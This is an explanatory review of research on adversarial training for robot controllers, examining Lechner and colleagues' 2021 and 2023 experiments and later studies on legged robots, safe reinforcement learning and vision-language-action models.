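In 2021, Lechner and colleagues concluded that the vision network's mistakes were transient, meaning isolated wrong outputs among correct ones, and that this confirmed their theory. They cited the uniform occurrence of mistakes across the scenarios. The counts are consistent with uniformity, because 18 random events over seven equally long scenarios would often be this uneven.

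But errors that occur in every scenario may be conditional rather than isolated, meaning that they are concentrated on one kind of input. For example, if the radius-2 network misread every image in which the operator's elbow was slightly bent, the mistakes would occur in all seven scenarios, because elbows bend in all of them. The scoring also hides the difference between isolated and conditional errors. Once a wrong "enable" has switched the robot on, further wrong "enable" outputs have no effect and are not counted, so a misreading that lasts two seconds scores the same as one that lasts a single frame.

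Settling the question would require the camera frames from just before and after each unwanted switch, and the network's output for each frame. Lechner and colleagues published only totals. Lechner is more careful in the thesis, writing that the sporadic errors "suggest" a tendency towards transient errors.

The case for conditional errors in the follow network is stronger, though one part adds little. Lechner and colleagues point out that whenever the level 1 network failed a scenario, the level 2 and level 3 networks failed it too.

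| Scenario | Standard | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Around boxes | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Out of a corner | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Through a gate | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Around a table | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Garage parking | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Narrow hallway | pass | fail | fail | fail |

The level 3 network failed every scenario, so its failures necessarily included those of the other networks. The only overlap that could be informative is that both of level 1's failures were among level 2's three. If the level 2 network had failed three scenarios at random, this would happen one time in seven. It would also happen if boxes and hallways were the hardest scenarios for any mediocre controller.

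The direction of travel is a better clue. The level 1 and level 2 networks failed only while driving forward, and Lechner adds in the thesis that no fault appeared in backward motion. The safety rules restrict only forward commands, so their side effects should appear in forward driving. This evidence would be more persuasive if we knew how much of each route was forward driving. A robot that follows a walking person may spend most of its time going forward, and would then make most of its mistakes there whatever their cause.

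In the narrow hallway, a wall beside the robot could trigger the level 1 rule only if the beams at 60 degrees from straight ahead measured 20 centimetres or less, which would put the wall within about 17 centimetres of the sensor ($0.2 \times \sin 60^\circ \approx 0.17$ metres). The rule therefore allowed the robot to drive on unless it was almost touching the wall. This is a rough check, but it suggests the network was probably failing on scans outside its safety domains, as the paper's theory predicts.

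Lechner and colleagues treat forward motion as near the border of the domains, but they did not measure how close those scans lay to it. They could have calculated the distance from the recorded scans. For instance, when the operator stands a metre ahead and nothing else is nearer, at least one reading would have to shrink by 80 centimetres before the scan entered a level 2 domain.

No test isolated systematic errors, which require a high loss on every input. The level 3 network failed every scenario, but by the paper's definitions it had a broad conditional error rather than a systematic one, because it still chose the right command for 53.2% of the validation scans and its mistakes probably fell mostly on scans that called for driving forward.

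### Whether the robot became less safe

TechTalks reported these results under a headline saying that adversarial training reduces the safety of robots. "Safety" is the right word for the vision network, because a robot that starts moving on its own is a hazard to anyone standing near it. Lechner told the site that this network "sporadically turned the robot on and off" without a clear command, which was annoying at best and could make the robot crash at worst.

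The published error totals combine switching on by mistake with switching off by mistake, but the two can be partly separated in the scenario where the operator gives no command. The robot begins that scenario switched off, so it must switch on by mistake before it can switch off by mistake. At least two of the radius-2 network's four errors there were therefore unwanted starts, as was the standard network's only error. The radius-1 network made no errors in this scenario.

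Lechner told TechTalks that the follow network, by contrast, had trouble with a narrow hallway that was "no problem" for the standard network, and the article calls it too defensive. A robot that stops in a hallway has failed at its task but may not have endangered anyone, although stopping on a motorway would be dangerous. Whether the certified network is less safe than the standard one depends on how often the standard network causes a collision and how much worse a collision is than a stall.

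A simple calculation shows how much these two numbers matter. Suppose that an attacker interferes with a share $p$ of all runs, that the standard network collides in every one of those runs, and that it otherwise drives perfectly. Suppose also that the level 1 network never collides but stalls in 2 of 7 runs, as in the test, whether or not anyone attacks it. If a collision is as bad as $C$ stalls, the two networks do equally well when

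$$p\,C=\frac{2}{7}$$

If a collision is no worse than a stall, the standard network is the better choice unless attackers interfere with more than about 29% of runs. If a collision is as bad as 100 stalls, that threshold falls to about 0.3%. These figures illustrate the trade-off and don't estimate this robot's risk. Two failures in seven runs are compatible with a true stall rate from about 4% to 71%, so the 0.3% threshold could be anywhere from 0.04% to 0.7%. The figures also assume that the level 1 network only stalls, but the paper doesn't report how it failed in the scenario with the boxes.

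Lechner told TechTalks that the team never saw the standard network crash the robot, and that this called into question the point of adversarial training. This is some evidence, but a short test can easily miss collisions. Seven runs without a crash are compatible with a crash rate as high as 35%. If a collision is as bad as 100 stalls, the standard network's crash rate would have to be below about 0.3% for that argument to hold. That rate must include crashes from all causes, because an unprovoked collision does the same damage as one caused by an attacker. Showing that the rate is this low with 95% confidence would take roughly 1,050 runs without a crash.

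A simpler option than either network was to enforce the level 1 rule in code. The rule is a condition on the laser readings, so a few lines could replace any forward command with "stay" whenever three neighbouring readings near the front were 20 centimetres or less. This would leave the standard network's weights unchanged and would work however far away the other readings were. Running that combination through the seven scenarios would also have shown whether the rule or the training was at fault, which the 2021 tests leave unclear. The rule would be too strict for the task if the robot still failed around the boxes and in the hallway, and the training would be at fault if it passed.

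## Later tests: better training methods and other robots

By 2022, researchers working on image classifiers had proposed several ways to reduce the accuracy lost through adversarial training. Three of the 2021 paper's five authors, joined by Alexander Amini, tested whether five of these methods would make adversarial training usable on robots. Lechner and colleagues published the study, which covers 456 trained networks and three tasks, in a robotics journal in March 2023.

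The team's first remedy was a larger network, because fitting the data smoothly takes far more parameters than just fitting it. They also tried a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and learns how each patch relates to the others. Other tests used activation functions that curve smoothly where the usual one has a kink, and stronger weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Finally, they tried adversarial weight perturbation, which shifts both the inputs and the network's weights slightly in harmful directions during training, so that the trained network tolerates small changes to its weights.

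### Driving through four seasons

In the closed-loop driving task, a network predicted the curvature of the road ahead from a car's camera images, and a simulator moved the car accordingly. The training images came from a human driver in summer and winter. Lechner and colleagues trained each type of network at attack radii from 0 to 8 and tested each one in 400 simulated runs. Half the runs used new summer and winter recordings, and half used autumn and night recordings, which were absent from the training data. A run counted as a crash if the car left the road.

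Most networks with standard training completed all 200 summer and winter runs without a crash. At the larger radii, no adversarially trained network drove safely even in those familiar seasons. Some remedies helped a little. A network with 7.7 million parameters performed better at large radii than the baseline with 440,000, and so did a transformer with 2 million. Stronger weight decay helped only at small radii, and the smooth activation function made the driving worse.

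None of the adversarially trained networks drove adequately in autumn or at night, even with the remedies. Adversarial training did the most harm in autumn. Standard training gave the best driving in all four conditions.

The autumn failures are better evidence of a conditional error than anything from the 2021 robot, because the team chose the seasons in advance. The experiment also compares the two kinds of training directly, which the 2021 theorem does not. However, the simulations contained no attacks, so they measure the drawbacks of adversarial training but not its benefits.

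### Wider networks on the laser task

The team repeated safety-domain training on the 2021 robot's follow network, using versions with up to 5.7 million parameters and five random seeds per setting. With standard training, the original design averaged 83.2% on the validation scans and the widest version averaged 85.2%. The best certified result was 78.7%, from the widest network at the mildest safety level. At the strictest level, no setting averaged above 53.9%.

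No certified setting reached the 80% that the team considered necessary for acceptable driving. That threshold is rough, and the best certified networks varied by several points between random seeds. As in 2021, the certified networks also trained for far longer than the standard ones, so overfitting may still explain some of the gap between them.

The result makes it less likely that the network was simply too small. By the rule of thumb in Lechner's thesis, a smooth fit to these scans needs about 1.46 million parameters. Two of the wider designs had well over that number, yet at the middle safety level the widest network gained only 2.2 points over the original. If size was no longer the limit, the problem is probably the safety rule or the loose bounds from interval bound propagation. The smooth activation didn't help either. Every certified network that used it averaged about 53%, which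 is in the range expected of a network that barely drives forward.

### Does the cost outweigh the gain tenfold?

According to the abstract, the loss of accuracy from adversarial training "still outweighs the improved robustness by an order of magnitude". Only the gesture task gives figures for both sides of that comparison. For this task, Lechner and colleagues collected 459 new images, unconnected with the training set, to measure clean accuracy. They measured robust accuracy on the old validation images, at a radius of 8. These are the most telling rows, each an average over five seeds:

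| Network | Training | Clean accuracy, new images | Robust accuracy, validation images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Standard | 93.5% | 2.3% |
| ResNet50 | Radius 2 | 76.0% | 55.3% |
| ResNet50 | Radius 8 | 51.8% | 60.7% |
| ViT-Small | Standard | 94.1% | 0.8% |
| ViT-Large | Standard | 85.9% | 20.8% |
| ViT-Large | Radius 2 | 89.6% | 67.1% |
| ViT-Large | Radius 8 | 47.2% | 58.0% |
| ViT-Large | Radius 8, with weight perturbation | 88.9% | 89.7% |

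The last row contradicts the abstract. The hardened ViT-Large is 3 points more accurate on clean images and 69 points more robust than the same transformer after standard training. The 3 points may be luck, given how much results varied between seeds, but there is no sign of a loss. A loss appears only in comparison with the best standard network, the much smaller ViT-Small, which is a fair comparison for someone choosing a network for a robot. The hardened ViT-Large is 5.2 points less accurate than ViT-Small on clean images and 88.9 points more robust.

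The claim could still be true if attacks are rare. Suppose an attacker alters a share $p$ of the images. ViT-Small and the hardened ViT-Large then do equally well when

$$5.2\,(1-p)=88.9\,p$$

which gives $p\approx5.5\%$. Below that, ViT-Small is the better choice. The expected loss is ten times the expected gain only if attackers alter fewer than about one image in 170. The paper doesn't make this argument or estimate how common attacks are.

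Its introduction gives a different version of the claim, that the side effects of adversarial training are ten times larger than the improvements from the *remedies*. This holds on the laser task at the strictest safety level, where the original network lost 31 points through certification and extra width recovered 2. At the middle level the ratio is about three to one. The claim fails on the gesture task, because moving from a ResNet50 to a ViT-Large with weight perturbation, both trained at radius 8, adds 37 points of clean accuracy and 29 of robust accuracy.

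One row is limited evidence. It is the best of 42 settings, and the attack was a repeated version of the one-step method, which is weaker than the sets of attacks now commonly used to test image classifiers. The clean and robust accuracies were also measured on different images, which is how the robust figure can exceed the clean one. Nobody measured robustness on the new images. The training method is also fragile, since it reduced the two largest ResNets to about 42% clean accuracy, roughly the score for answering "idle" every time.

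Among the transformers, though, clean accuracy rose with size. With weight perturbation at radius 8, it was 66.6% for ViT-Small (22 million parameters), 80.0% for ViT-Base (86 million) and 88.9% for ViT-Large (304 million). The rule of thumb gives about 359 million parameters for this dataset, and the network closest to that size did best. The team concluded that larger transformers and better training might close the gap entirely, but they did not test any of these networks on the robot.

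### Hardening against altered images and readings

The driving networks had learned to withstand small changes to individual pixels but failed when the whole scene changed colour or went dark. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, reported a similar result for agents that play Atari video games from the screen image. These agents learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score. Two methods, one of which used interval bound propagation, had made some of the agents more resistant to small pixel changes. Korkmaz then altered the screen image in ways that require no knowledge of the agent, such as brightening, blurring or slightly rotating it.

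Over a range of brightness shifts, the adversarially trained agent lost almost all of its performance, while the standard agent lost very little. Korkmaz's explanation is that pixel attacks mostly add fine detail to an image, while a brightness shift changes the whole image, and training against one kind of change can make a network more vulnerable to the other.

The paper's main table gives weaker support for the conclusion that standard agents are more robust. It compares the agents on two games under six alterations of fixed strength. The standard agents lost at least 96% of their score above the game's minimum in every case, and the hardened agents lost at least 80% in 23 cases out of 24. The one exception favours hardening, because one hardened agent lost almost nothing when the screen was blurred in the game BankHeist, while the standard agent lost 98%. The conclusion therefore depends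 on the tests that varied the strength of each alteration.

Adversarial training can also fail against the kind of attack it targets. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) attacked the numerical sensor readings used by controllers for simulated cars and drones. The controllers had learned to earn a high task score while limiting safety violations. In one drone task, a violation is a time step in which the drone leaves its corridor or exceeds a speed limit. Under attack, the standard controller averaged 66 violations per run, while two adversarially trained versions averaged 108 and 210. On a car task, the same two training methods reduced violations by about a third.

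A different defence, which applies the idea behind TRADES to sensor readings, worked better. The most protective version reduced violations in the drone task to zero. But even when there was no attack, this kind of defence lowered the return to 553, from 1,137 for the standard controller, and the researchers excluded another version because its return was close to zero. A drone that hardly moves will not break a speed limit, so some of the protection may come from doing less of the task.

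Fan and colleagues also found that, on another car task, controllers from a different training algorithm drove more cautiously even though they had not been hardened against attacks. They drove more slowly, with returns of 721 to 794 compared with 853, and committed no violations under small and medium-strength attacks.

### Hardening against pushes and slips

Results for walking robots are more favourable. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested a controller for a four-legged robot that had already done well in a demanding underground robotics competition. They trained a second network to make the robot fall by combining small pushes, awkward steering commands and errors in the robot's estimate of its tilt. They kept the tilt errors within 3 degrees, because the real robot's estimate can be off by nearly that much during an ordinary walk on flat ground.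 A sequence of steering commands and tilt errors, without any pushes, made the real robot lose its balance on a level floor.

The team then continued training the controller in simulation, with the adversary in 5% of cases and the usual random disturbances in the rest. Afterwards, newly trained adversaries could no longer topple the robot, even with tilt errors of up to 5 degrees. The robot also kept its footing on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where the original controller had quickly lost balance. The extra training had little effect on how accurately the robot followed speed commands, with the error changing by less than 0.01 metres per second across four kinds of terrain. According to the paper, however, exposing too many of the simulated robots to the adversary can make the controller over-conservative.

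In a test on a simpler controller, four kinds of random pushing caused no falls in 1,000 simulated trials, but a learned adversary limited to the same force made the robot fall every time. This result is relevant to Lechner's remark that the 2021 robot never crashed under standard training.

Two-legged robots benefited too. In Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, the adversary could disturb the robot's readings, commands and joints, but paid a penalty for every attack and so learned to strike only when the robot was vulnerable, such as at the foot of a staircase. On real terrain, the resulting controller succeeded more often than one trained with random disturbances:

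| Terrain (20 attempts each) | Random disturbances in training | Adversary in training |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 55% | 90% |
| Stairs | 45% | 85% |
| Gravel | 70% | 90% |
| Sand | 70% | 90% |
| Grass | 80% | 95% |

These were ordinary walks with no attacker, so here adversarial training improved the everyday performance that it had damaged in 2021. However, the improvement was over a controller trained with random disturbances, and the real-terrain trials did not include one trained without any disturbances. The team also trained controllers against an adversary that attacked constantly, and in undisturbed simulation these did worse than the controller trained with random disturbances.

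Two differences from the 2021 experiments probably explain the better results. First, walking robots slip and misjudge their tilt in ordinary use, so training against the worst slips also prepares them for common ones. But a camera almost never produces the precise pixel pattern that fools a classifier, and learning to resist that pattern may use up capacity the task needs. Second, adversarial training on the gesture images altered every example, whereas the walking controllers faced an adversary in a small share of cases or only at critical moments.

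### Vision-language-action models

The newest learned controllers are vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) makes one such model, π0, more robust to several kinds of disturbance at once. The method trains the model on worst-case errors in the robot's movements. It also trains the model to produce the same movement when the image or the wording of the instruction changes but the task does not. During training, it repeatedly selects the disturbance that currently does the most harm.

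On simulated handling tasks, the hardened model succeeded 95.5% of the time without disturbances, compared with 96.0% for the original. Its average success under 17 disturbances rose from 62.6% to 76.6%. It improved under all 17, including changes in lighting, so it showed no sign of the brittleness that Korkmaz found. But dead pixels and random image noise accounted for nearly half of the total improvement, and success under external forces, which were not part of the training, rose only from 37.1% to 40.8%.

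Choosing the disturbances well mattered, since picking them at random gave an average success rate of 61.8%, slightly below the original model's. On a real robot arm, both the original and hardened models completed every undisturbed task. With 100 demonstrations to learn from, the hardened model succeeded in 95% of disturbed trials of one task, compared with 65% for the original.

A more hostile test comes from Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, a study of adversarial patches, which are patterns that an attacker places in the camera's view. The team compared two defences. One is adversarial training on the task itself. The other takes the changes that such training made to a model's visual network on *other* tasks and adds them to the model for the new task, which saves training again. Each cell gives the success rate without a patch, then with one:

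| Model and task set | Standard | Adversarial training on the task | Defence transferred from other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Goal | 79.2% / 0.0% | 77.2% / 60.4% | 74.4% / 59.2% |
| OpenVLA, Long | 53.8% / 0.0% | 51.0% / 27.6% | 52.2% / 27.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Goal | 97.2% / 22.2% | 96.4% / 96.2% | 97.2% / 95.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Long | 93.2% / 10.0% | 92.6% / 85.2% | 92.4% / 79.4% |
| π0, Goal | 93.8% / 49.6% | 92.2% / 89.4% | 92.8% / 89.8% |
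| π0, Long | 81.0% / 32.8% | 78.6% / 72.6% | 75.8% / 71.4% |

Adversarial training on the task lowered clean success by between 0.6 and 2.8 points. Each of those differences is small enough to be chance, but all six are drops, so a loss of a point or two is probably real. The transferred defence did not lower clean success in one case and lowered it by about 5 points in two others. These losses are far smaller than the 26.5 points of clean accuracy that the 2021 gesture classifier lost at a radius of 2, and the protection is much greater. Like the ViT-Large in the 2023 follow-up, the networks in these tests are large and were first trained on a great deal of other data.

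The protection is narrow, however. After adversarial training against one type of patch, OpenVLA succeeded in 60.4% of runs on the Goal tasks with that type in view, but in only 2.8% with another type. A defence designed with the second type in mind achieved success rates of 74.6% and 73.0% respectively, and barely reduced success without a patch. Patches tailored to the adversarially trained model also did more damage, cutting OpenVLA-OFT's success on the Long tasks from 85.2% to 43.8%.

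Finally, the team ran 400 trials of each defence on a real robot arm with a printed patch in view. The average success rate was 20.3% for the standard models, 48.5% after adversarial training on the task and 45.8% with the transferred defence. Without a patch, the standard models succeeded 68% of the time. The paper doesn't give this figure for the defended models, so how much the defences reduce a physical robot's performance in ordinary use, the question at issue in 2021, has still not been measured.
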